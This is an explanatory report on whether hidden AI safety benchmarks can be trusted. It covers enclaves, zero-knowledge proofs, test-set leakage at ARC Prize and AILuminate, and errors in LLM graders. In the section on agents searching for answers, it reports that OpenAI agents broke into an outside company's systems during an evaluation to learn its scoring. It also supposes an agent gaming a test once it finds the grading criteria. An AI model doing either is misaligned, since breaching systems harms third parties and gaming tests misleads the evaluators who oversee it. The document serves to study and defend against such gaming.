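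These gaps matter more because the cloud provider in the pilot was Google, the company AVERI was trying to keep the prompts from. Enclaves protect their users from the cloud provider as long as it doesn't collude with the chip manufacturer. AVERI had to rely partly on Google for the evidence that Google couldn't read the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports.

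The pilot probably protects well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. It protects less well against a company determined to cheat, though cheating would take deliberate work by people who could be caught. Google could run the test on another company's cloud, but it would then be trusting an enclave to keep its weights from a competitor.

Other demonstrations have had similar problems. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system that a Stanford group built on Microsoft's cloud. The group acknowledges that it had to trust Microsoft because part of the underlying software was closed. It also trusted the chip manufacturers, NVIDIA and AMD. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves too, so the reliability of an attestation depends on the chip's latest security fixes.

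Even a flawless enclave proves only that a certain program ran on certain data. If the fraud prompts leave out phone-payment scams, the attested test won't cover them either. If a grader misses a fifth of violations, the enclave will certify a violation rate that is a fifth too low. In the pilot, people graded the responses after decrypting them, so the attestation couldn't cover the grades.

### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

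A developer could also submit an unusually cautious version of its chatbot to the enclave and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for this. The enclave publishes a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test items and the grading code. When a customer uses the product, the model runs in an enclave again. This enclave won't start if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and it signs each reply so that the customer can confirm which model produced it.

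The developer would have to run the whole product in enclaves, not just the test, so the cost matters much more. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model on Amazon's enclaves, which work only with ordinary processors. They report that this cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. The ratio appears to be about 48 based on their own prices, which were $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The 21.7 figure appears to compare the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They expect a factor of about five with graphics chips that support enclaves, but it could be far lower, given NVIDIA's overhead figure of under 5%.

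The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave's memory, and its accuracy on MMLU was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The design can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two are equally safe. A hash of the weights also would not cover a filter that the developer places around the model, even though such a filter can make a chatbot much safer or less safe.

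Customers and testers still have to trust the maker of the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would make a false score harder to produce, because someone would have to compromise all of them. But it would also make a leak more likely, because compromising one chip would be enough to expose the prompts.

### Proving a score with mathematics alone

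A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a calculation was done correctly without trusting a chip or seeing the private numbers used in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply this to benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and, for each test item, produces a proof that a model with that hash gave a particular output. Readers can check the proofs and add up the score themselves, or the developer can combine the proofs into a single proof of the total.

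The same method can check the product that customers use. A customer who gets a suspicious answer can challenge the developer to prove that the audited model produced it. The developer can supply the proof later, so the method doesn't slow down ordinary answers. Occasional random challenges would discourage the developer from switching models.

The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 parameters, and one proof took 46 minutes to generate, although checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so proving 1,000 refusals of 50 tokens each at that speed would take a single machine more than four years. Commercial models are many thousands of times larger. The timings are from 2024, and the work can be split among many machines, but in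 November 2026 Karamuk and colleagues still described such proofs as requiring far more computation than their own method.

Zero-knowledge proofs also do little to keep test items secret from developers. Whoever produces the proof needs both the model's weights and the prompts, so a developer that proves its own score has to see the test. The proof can hide the prompts from everyone else, but South and colleagues point out that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. The method therefore suits a published benchmark better than a hidden one.

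Some information about the model can also leak. *FairZK* (2025) is a system for proving that a model meets a mathematical measure of fairness. It keeps the model's weights secret but reveals the number and sizes of its layers, which many developers also treat as trade secrets.

### Publishing questions without the true answers

Another option is to publish the questions and protect only the answers. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, gives its items to people who agree to its terms and stores the answers in encrypted files, which the testing software decrypts only in memory. This should keep the answers out of text that developers scrape from the internet, but it won't stop a user who has the software from extracting them. *QuArch* also keeps some items completely hidden.

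*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs no encryption. The benchmark's makers rewrite each question so that it has several correct answers, then pick one at random for the published key. For example, they might change "What is 6 × 7?" to "What is 6 × 7, plus either 0 or 1 chosen at random?" Both 42 and 43 are then correct, but the key lists only one. A system that has never seen the key will match it half the time on average, however good it is at arithmetic.

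A score well above 50% is therefore a sign that the system trained on the key. On 1,000 such questions, a system that always answers correctly but hasn't seen the key would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 55% or more. Outsiders can run the whole test themselves. They have to trust only that the makers chose the key at random and kept no pre-publication list of it that a developer could have seen.

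This method makes the test less precise. Systems that know 90% and 80% of the answers would score about 45% and 40%, so the gap between them halves, and the makers need more questions to measure it reliably.

The method works for factual questions, including those that test whether a model has dangerous knowledge. It would do little for the fraud test, which has no answer key to randomise. A developer could still train a model on refusals, and even a perfect score would not reveal this.

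## Do hidden test sets stay hidden?

The first disagreement among the four positions is over whether hidden test items stay out of developers' hands. If they do, the case for secrecy is strong and secure chips may not be worth their cost. If they don't, buyers have given up the chance to inspect the test for little in return.

Secrecy can fail in at least four ways. Test items can remain on a developer's servers after a test. Repeated scores can reveal something about undisclosed items. A developer can train for a test's format without having any of its items. An AI agent can also search for the test or its answers while it works.

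ARC Prize offers the best evidence on stored items and known formats because it publishes its policies, its scores and some of its doubts, though its tests measure reasoning, not safety. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions.

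### ARC Prize's three sets

Anyone can download ARC Prize's public tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two further sets for ARC-AGI-2, one semi-private and one private, with 120 tasks each. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models over the internet. It keeps the private tasks for final scoring in its annual contest, where entrants submit programs that run offline.

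ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out several defences for the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize requires zero data retention, a promise to keep neither the prompts nor the outputs. It leaves web search off because a model that searched for a task would send it to another company. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that a leak of old tasks matters less.

ARC Prize normally tests a commercial service's models only if the service earns more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with so many customers needs a model that works on other tasks too. That is true, but such a company also has the most to gain from publicity about a record score.

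Outsiders can't verify that a company has deleted something. A written agreement is better than OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath and gives ARC Prize grounds to act if it discovers a breach, but it doesn't help ARC Prize discover one.

The yearly schedule has also become too slow. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in early September, less than six months after the benchmark's release. A test with scores that high is nearly saturated, even if none of its tasks have leaked.

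### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Zero retention depends on the developer being willing to offer it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began storing all prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a harmful prompt, hoping that one will work.

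ARC Prize declined to run its semi-private tasks on the model. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

ARC Prize did eventually post scores for Fable 5, and now lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry gives the model's release date, not the date of the test. It has no score for ARC-AGI-3, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes to ARC Prize a figure of about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models.

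ARC Prize doesn't appear to have explained what changed. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic made an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successors for a limited time. It also describes a replacement, due in phases from autumn 2026, that will let customers keep the stored data on cloud systems they control. But the temporary offer is for customers' "own internal business applications", which doesn't obviously include an outside benchmark, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

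A company can store a prompt without training on it. Anthropic says that its staff can't read stored conversations by default, that it logs every access, and that it normally deletes the data after 30 days. These measures may be enough to protect a puzzle about coloured grids.

Safety benchmarks are at greater risk of exposure because they consist largely of prompts that Anthropic's automated systems are designed to flag. Approved staff can read flagged conversations, and Anthropic can keep data for longer than 30 days if it is investigating a safety problem. In tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. The invented fraud test would also look suspicious, because its 1,000 requests for help with scams, many of them similar, closely resemble the attack that Anthropic wants to detect.

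ARC Prize could wait because nobody needed its score to sell anything. If a procurement contract required the fraud test, the test's makers would have to either expose the prompts or leave buyers without a grade for one of the most capable models on the market.

### Testing the three-point rule

ARC Prize has one numerical check for overfitting. It verifies an outside team's score only if the public and semi-private results agree, which on ARC-AGI-2 means they differ by at most 3 percentage points.

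This is too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system's true success rate on tasks of this kind is *p* and each set has *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

standard error = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a true rate of 50%, this is about 6.5 points, more than twice the permitted gap. An honest system would break the rule about two-thirds of the time.

| True success rate | Standard error of the difference | Chance that an honest system breaks the rule |
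|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 points | About 65% |
| 75% | 5.6 points | About 60% |
| 90% | 3.9 points | About 45% |
| 95% | 2.8 points | About 30% |

These figures are calculated as if both sets were drawn at random from the same pool. ARC Prize used human testers to match the sets' difficulty, which should narrow the gap somewhat, but people and AI systems don't always find the same tasks hard. Each set would need about 2,100 tasks to bring the false alarm rate down to one in twenty at a 50% success rate.

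Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, shows how easily a gap can arise between public and semi-private scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists six failures on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the model's highest setting, a success rate of 95%. The model's semi-private score was 90.4%. The 4.6-point gap would fail the rule, which ARC Prize applies to outside teams but not to commercial models. The gap is also less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

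The rule can also miss real leaks. If a system that would otherwise score 50% had memorised a tenth of the semi-private tasks, its semi-private score would rise to only 55%, well within the noise. If it had memorised a tenth of both sets, the two scores would rise together, so the rule would not detect the leak.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, because a narrowing gap may mean that semi-private tasks have leaked. Public tasks are easy to train on, so public scores should normally be inflated, and semi-private scores will catch up if those tasks leak too. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the three-point rule, which counts a small gap in a system's favour. Gaps also shrink as systems improve, since two scores of at least 98% can't be more than 2 points apart.

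The first semi-private results, from 2024, show that a gap between public and semi-private scores can have several explanations. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won a 2020 contest scored 39% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 17% on the new semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. A method that had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs scored 42% and 43%. ARC Prize suggested four possible causes that the scores alone couldn't distinguish: small samples, contamination, solutions that fitted the public examples too closely, and easier public tasks.

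### What repeated scores give away

An entrant can learn about hidden answers from its scores alone. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and an entrant who knows none of them submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%. The entrant reverses every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers should score about 60%, although the entrant would still get only about half of any new questions right.

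*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard designed to resist this. It publishes a new score only when an entrant beats its previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the fraud test used a margin of 0.5 points and a developer's best violation rate was 3.0%, a new version that scored 2.7% would still be listed at 3.0%. If the next version scored 2.2%, the leaderboard would show 2.0%.

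The entrant therefore can't follow small, lucky rises in the score. It also receives little information in total, because with a margin of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, its score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions it submits. Blum and Hardt count every possible sequence of replies under this limit and show that the test is unlikely to be badly wrong on any of them.

Their main result covers an entrant that makes *k* submissions to a test with *n* items and adapts each one to the earlier replies. With high probability, the gap between the published best score and the true best is at most

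*C* × (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

where *C* is a constant and scores run from 0 to 1. The number of submissions matters only through its logarithm, so a thousand extra attempts do little harm. On a leaderboard that publishes every score, as Kaggle's did, the error can grow with the square root of *k*. A hundred times as many submissions can then mean ten times the error.

AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts. For a test of that size and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives about 8 points before multiplying by *C*. Blum and Hardt also give an inequality with no unknown constant. With a margin of 5 points, it guarantees with 95% probability that the best published score is within about 15 points of the true value. With a million submissions, that distance would rise to only about 18 points.

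That is a strong guarantee against a million attempts, but it is no use for a safety grade. A chatbot with a violation rate of 2% could never improve by 5 points, so the leaderboard would never update its score. The guarantee also covers the worst case. Ordinary sampling error at a 2% violation rate is only about 0.13 points with 12,000 prompts, so a smaller margin would be more practical, though it would weaken the guarantee. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant. They also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), or roughly 2 points in this example, again ignoring a constant factor.

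A developer with several accounts can partly defeat the scheme. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A set of 12,000 items would protect against a company with ten accounts about as well as 1,200 would against a company with one. A developer could gain the same advantage without using false names if ten start-ups each submitted a chatbot built on its model and it learned from all ten grades.

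In practice, repeated scoring may be one of the slower ways a hidden test set leaks. Entrants in the contests that Blum and Hardt studied could read the questions and choose each answer. A chatbot's developer can't read the hidden prompts, and most prompts in a refusal test have the same right response. The developer can only change the chatbot, watch the score and keep whatever helps. When Blum and Hardt tried their method on submissions to a real Kaggle photo contest, they found little overfitting even without it.

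ARC Prize relies on telling developers not to use its tests to improve their models, and on keeping a spare test set. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries. The running leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, and the final ranking used the private ones. Under Blum and Hardt's formula, leaderboard scores based on only 120 tasks could be off by more than 40 points after that many submissions. The final ranking was more trustworthy because entrants hadn't used the private scores to guide their work.

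### Training for a known format

A model may do well on hidden tasks because its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers did it on purpose. Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends each grid to a model as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, but Gemini's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses.

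Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. This isn't evidence that anyone leaked a semi-private task, because the public tasks use the same colours as the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much familiarity with ARC raised Gemini's score.

Similarity between the public and hidden sets can weaken a hidden test. ARC Prize calibrated its ARC-AGI-2 sets closely so that a difference in scores would be meaningful, but a closer match also makes the public tasks better practice for the hidden ones. AILuminate has the same problem because its practice and official prompts come from one pool.

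ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be a fresh start, and early scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 for the format of ARC-AGI-3. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was in development after the benchmark became public. Anthropic could have paid people to solve similar games and record their reasoning, then rewarded the model for exploring, planning and working out rules. Anthropic hasn't said whether it did this.

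The main evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of this type.

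Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. A game with familiar mechanics may also be a poor test of how either model handles new ones. ARC Prize credits the gain to better logical reasoning. It hadn't seen a model translate games into algebra and work out equations for reflections, as Opus 5 did. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

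Part of the apparent lead may have come from how ARC Prize ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. If the same held for the semi-private games, its score there would have been about 23% instead of 7.8%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the settings might have helped Opus 5 too, but a later test supports the idea that the setup affects scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same "high" reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

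ARC Prize had also changed its instructions to models when it tested Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize kept their existing scores. Comparisons between those models and Opus 5 therefore reflect changes in both the models and the test.

The known format probably explains some of Opus 5's gain, because a model that had only become better at unfamiliar games should have pulled further ahead on Witness. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gain the format explains. Witness is private, so outsiders can't check whether its games are easier or whether there are too few of them to show a difference.

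High scores don't require a leak. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's program scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in this year's contest, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Those tasks had never been sent to commercial servers. The result makes scores above 90% on the semi-private set look less suspicious, though entrants could have trained for the format on the public tasks.

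Training for the format of a safety benchmark is harder to condemn, since it may well make the chatbot safer. It becomes a problem when criminals phrase their requests differently from the test's writers. Hiding the items doesn't solve this, and developers can learn from a public design which format to prepare for.

### Agents that look for the answers

All of these leaks happen when someone at the developer stores, studies or imitates a test. An AI agent with access to a computer may be able to get information about a test by itself. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, found that OpenAI agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

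A developer's promise does not protect against this, because a model may search for the test without the developer's approval or knowledge. ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default, and it audits the code of outside submissions for connections to unknown services. These measures work for puzzles, but a test of whether an agent would help a fraudster open bank accounts has to give the agent a browser, which it might also use to reach the test's documentation or, if the testers are careless, the machine that holds the prompts.

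The fraud test has hardly any answer key to steal, but an agent that discovered the grading criteria could refuse every suspicious request until the test ended. Its grade would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. Testers can reduce the risk by keeping the prompts and the grader on a separate network and reading the agent's logs before they accept a score. They could also plant false scoring rules and see whether the agent starts to follow them.

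### Comparing used items with unused ones

The most useful evidence would come from reserve items that the test makers chose at random and have not yet used. A few years after a test begins, the makers can run the same system on the used and unused items on the same day, with the same grader. If the system does much better on the used items, those items have probably leaked.

A random split makes the two groups about equally hard, and testers can use an older model's results to correct for any difference that remains. Suppose a chatbot that finished training before the test began violates the rules on 2.4% of used prompts and 2.6% of reserve prompts. The reserve prompts seem slightly harder. If a new chatbot violates the rules on 1.4% of used prompts and 2.2% of reserve prompts, its gap is 0.6 points wider than the old one's, and a likely reason is that prompts leaked in the meantime.

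Sets of 12,000 prompts are large enough to reveal a serious leak but not a small one. If a model had memorised 30% of the used prompts, its violation rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.4%, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. Memorising 10% would lower the rate only to 1.8%, and a drop that small often happens by chance.

Reserve prompts also lose their value once they reach a developer's server, so the benchmark's makers could use only a fraction of them each year unless they ran the model offline or in an enclave. The right experiment would compare scores on the reserve prompts with scores on the official ones. Google's August pilot came close because it used AILuminate's reserve prompts, but the partners published no score to compare.

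ARC Prize could do something similar now with models that anyone can download. It could run them offline on both its semi-private and its private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and compare the scores of models from before and after the semi-private tasks were first sent to commercial servers. Each set has 120 tasks, so the comparison would reveal only a large leak.

Comparing scores on used and reserve items can't detect training for the format, because both sets share it. Detecting that would require new items that measure the same thing in a different form, which is the aim of Witness for ARC-AGI-3. For a safety test such as AILuminate, it would require requests from outside writers. If chatbots did equally well on used and reserve prompts but much worse on the outside writers' requests, the prompts would have stayed secret, but the grade would still be misleading. If chatbots did about equally well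 on all three, buyers would have good reason to trust the hidden test. A gap between used and reserve prompts would strengthen the case for enclaves, or for replacing the prompts after every round.

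## Who checks the grader?

A test with secret prompts can still give the wrong grade, because the person or program that decides whether each response breaks the rules can make mistakes. People would be too slow to grade the 12,000 responses in AILuminate's official test, and Ghosh and colleagues add that human judgements are hard to repeat consistently. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help" would also fail, since a chatbot can apologise and then write a scam message anyway. MLCommons therefore uses language models to grade the responses, and keeps most details of the grader secret.

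### Why MLCommons hides its grader

A developer that had the grader could use it to check each of its chatbot's draft responses and send the user a refusal in place of any draft that failed. MLCommons wants to prevent this because such a product could get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

Suppose a chatbot violates the rules on 3% of prompts and the grader misses 5% of violations. If the chatbot used the grader to filter its responses, the official test would find no violations, because the filter would already have removed every response the grader would flag. The chatbot would get an "Excellent", which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, but its true rate would be 5% of 3%, or 0.15%.

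The filter would also have made the chatbot 20 times safer in the test, but the gain could be smaller in real conversations because the grader is specialized. Ghosh and colleagues explain that it is easier to train a grader for a single benchmark, whose prompts its makers know, but that the result is much less useful elsewhere. If the grader missed 40% of violations in real conversations, the filter would cut the chatbot's violation rate there from 3% to only 1.2%. That is eight times the rate in the test, and the grade would not reflect the difference.

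AILuminate's rules discourage any technique that raises scores without a matching gain in safety, and a developer that breaks the rules risks a permanent ban. MLCommons enforces this partly through developers' own declarations, so keeping the grader secret is a sensible extra precaution, though an incomplete one. The online practice test uses the secret grader. If it returned a verdict on every response, a developer could train a copy of the grader on those verdicts, whereas a total score would reveal much less about the grader.

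### How the grader reaches a verdict

In version 1.0, the grader was an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts are combined. Some were guard models, which developers train to recognise unsafe text, and MLCommons trained them further for AILuminate. Others were general-purpose models with detailed instructions. MLCommons used several models because it worried that a single ready-made one might favour chatbots from its own developer. It doesn't disclose which models it chose or how it combined their verdicts.

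The extra training data came from several chatbots' responses to practice prompts. MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of these responses. Three people marked each one as violating or not, and the majority decided the label.

Under majority voting, a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so the label doesn't show how close a case was. Close cases can arise under AILuminate's rules, which allow a character in a story to encourage a crime but forbid a chatbot to give users information beyond common knowledge that helps them commit one. If a user asks for a scene in which a con man texts his neighbour, and the chatbot writes a message good enough to use in a real scam, a rater could reasonably apply either rule.

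Mistakes in the labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure the grader's error rate. If three raters each independently mislabel 10% of responses, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of them. With labels that inaccurate, no one can tell whether a grader's error rate is 1% or 2%. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they need clearer guidelines, more meetings with raters and more raters per response.

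MLCommons can also make each model in the ensemble stricter or more lenient, using a measure of its uncertainty called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0.08 when one verdict has a probability of 99%, and 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, when it has a probability of 60%. A strict setting could flag any response for which the entropy is high, even if "safe" is the more probable verdict.

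MLCommons prioritized repeatable results and a low false-safe rate. Keeping that rate low leads to more false alarms, but most chatbots have had safety training and rarely break the rules, so a grader that missed the few violations would be of little use. Ghosh and colleagues write that the grader has a high false-unsafe rate, but in an appendix checklist they state that it reliably achieves a low one. They give no figure for either error rate, and MLCommons doesn't appear to have published one since.

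They do say that grader error is the largest source of error they have observed, and that the error band around a result can span several grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a page for users, says more mildly that there "may be uncertainty" in the scores and lists grader errors as one possible cause.

### How grader errors change a grade

AILuminate gives an "Excellent" for an absolute violation rate, and its other grades for the ratio between the chatbot's rate and the reference system's.

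| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons looks at chatbots with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It finds the two that break the rules least often and uses the higher of their rates, so at least two such chatbots always earn a "Good" or better.

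If a chatbot's true violation rate is *t*, the grader's false-safe rate is *s* and its false-unsafe rate is *u*, the measured violation rate is:

*m* = *t*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*)*u*

The measured violation rate is made up of the violations that the grader catches and the acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. MLCommons doesn't publish the grader's error rates, so this example uses an invented false-safe rate of 5% and false-unsafe rate of 1%. In the example, the chatbot's true violation rate is 1%, and the reference system's is 3%.

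| Out of 12,000 responses | Chatbot | Reference system |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 120 | 360 |
| Violations that the grader catches | 114 | 342 |
| Acceptable responses that it flags | 119 | 116 |
| Total flagged | 233 | 458 |
| Measured violation rate | 1.94% | 3.82% |

The chatbot would be graded "Very Good" on its true ratio of 0.33, but it gets a "Good" because the measured ratio is 0.51. More than half of its recorded violations are mistakes by the grader, even though the grader correctly judges 99% of acceptable responses.

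Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing each chatbot with a reference system substantially reduces the problem, because the same bias affects both. This helps, but the grader adds about the same number of false alarms to each total, which pulls every ratio towards 1. This makes safe chatbots look worse and unsafe ones look better. For example, a chatbot that breaks the rules 9% of the time has a true ratio of 3.0 and should get a "Poor", but its measured ratio would be about 2.5, a "Fair".

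A faultless chatbot would also miss an "Excellent", because the grader would flag 120 of its 12,000 responses and the grade allows only 12. Ghosh and colleagues present an "Excellent" as a goal for developers and report that no chatbot had come close to it when they wrote. If the grader's false-unsafe rate is above 0.1%, no developer can expect to reach that goal by making its chatbot safer.

Comparison with a reference system also fails if the grader misjudges some chatbots more often than others. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules as often as the reference system, but because it explains its refusals at length, the grader wrongly flags 3% of its acceptable responses, compared with 1% for the reference system. Its ratio would be 1.51, and it would get a "Fair" because of its writing style.

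### When graders disagree

A score also depends on which model grades the responses. Messing (2026) estimated this effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using 36 of AILuminate's public demo prompts. Three language models graded 141 responses from four developers' chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the graders disagreed mostly about the rest, often over whether a refusal was adequate. Messing then calculated how much of the uncertainty in the average score came from each source.

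| Source of uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Graders disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Graders react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Responses within a hazard category vary | 20.8% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

Together, the graders account for 73% of the uncertainty. Their share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever grader Messing removed, so no single grader was responsible.

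Test makers usually reduce uncertainty by adding prompts, but this has a limit. With *n* responses and *k* graders, a simplified version of Messing's formula is:

error variance = *R*/*n* + *G*/*k* + *D*/(*nk*)

*R* is the variation between responses, *G* is the variation in strictness between graders, and *D* is graders' disagreement about particular responses. Adding responses doesn't reduce *G*/*k*. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. If the variation in Messing's experiment were typical of the official test, roughly 90% or more of the uncertainty remaining with 12,000 responses would come from graders' strictness and their reactions to wording.

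An ordinary margin of error leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader and instructions. Messing found that the usual standard error was 53–70% too small on the safety prompts and in a separate test on political ideology. Using three graders and three sets of instructions instead of one of each would cut the error on the safety test by about half, at nine times the cost. A much larger design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

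Using several graders also reduces the gain from entering many versions of a model and publishing the best score. Messing projected this gain for 27 versions on Chatbot Arena if AI graders replaced the site's human voters. It would be 41 points with one grader and one set of instructions, but 7 with three graders and five sets of instructions, compared with 10 for human voters.

These results show how much graders differ but don't establish which is right. Messing chose three graders other than AILuminate's own, so the percentages may not apply to official grades. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work, and Messing has since accepted a job at Google DeepMind. The findings are unflattering to AILuminate, which makes a bias in MLCommons' favour less likely.

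MLCommons cites Messing to support its plan to send difficult cases to human reviewers, but it attributes 44–61% of the variance to graders disagreeing about individual items. Messing's paper attributes 16.7% to that disagreement and 44% to differences in graders' overall strictness, which together make about 61%. MLCommons may have used another draft. The distinction matters because Messing recommends human review where graders disagree about particular cases, but recalibrating or removing a grader that is too strict or too lenient overall.

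AILuminate may no longer use an ensemble. According to Messing, since version 1.2 MLCommons has used a deterministic grader that it trained itself. A deterministic grader gives the same verdict each time it reads the same response, so it also repeats its mistakes. With only one grader, there are no disagreements that might reveal those mistakes. An MLCommons web page still describes a "tuned ensemble", so buyers can't easily tell which kind of grader produced a grade.

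Using several graders isn't automatically better than using one, though. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that AI graders don't share a common definition of safety, and that adding poorly matched ones can make results more variable. It also warns against measuring reliability by the percentage of verdicts on which graders agree. If two graders each flag 6% of responses and agree 94% of the time, each flags only half of the responses that the other flags. They would agree about 89% of the time even if they flagged responses at random. A common correction for chance puts their agreement at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

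### Who could certify a grader

If the grader has to stay secret, somebody with access to it could vouch for it. There are at least five candidates.

| Certifier | What it would see | Who would pay | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's maker | Everything | Its members and sponsors | Its own board |
| Academic panel | Methods and policies, but few individual results | The maker, or nobody | The maker's board decides whether to follow its advice |
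| Confidential outside reviewer | What the maker agrees to show | The maker, or donors | Usually nobody outside the contract |
| Accredited laboratory | The grader and the records it needs for a defined test | The maker, as a customer | An accreditation body |
| Government institute | What the maker agrees to show, or the law requires | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators |

MLCommons knows its grader best and can fix it, but it would be checking its own work. Its board includes large companies, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their chatbots included in the first round of results.

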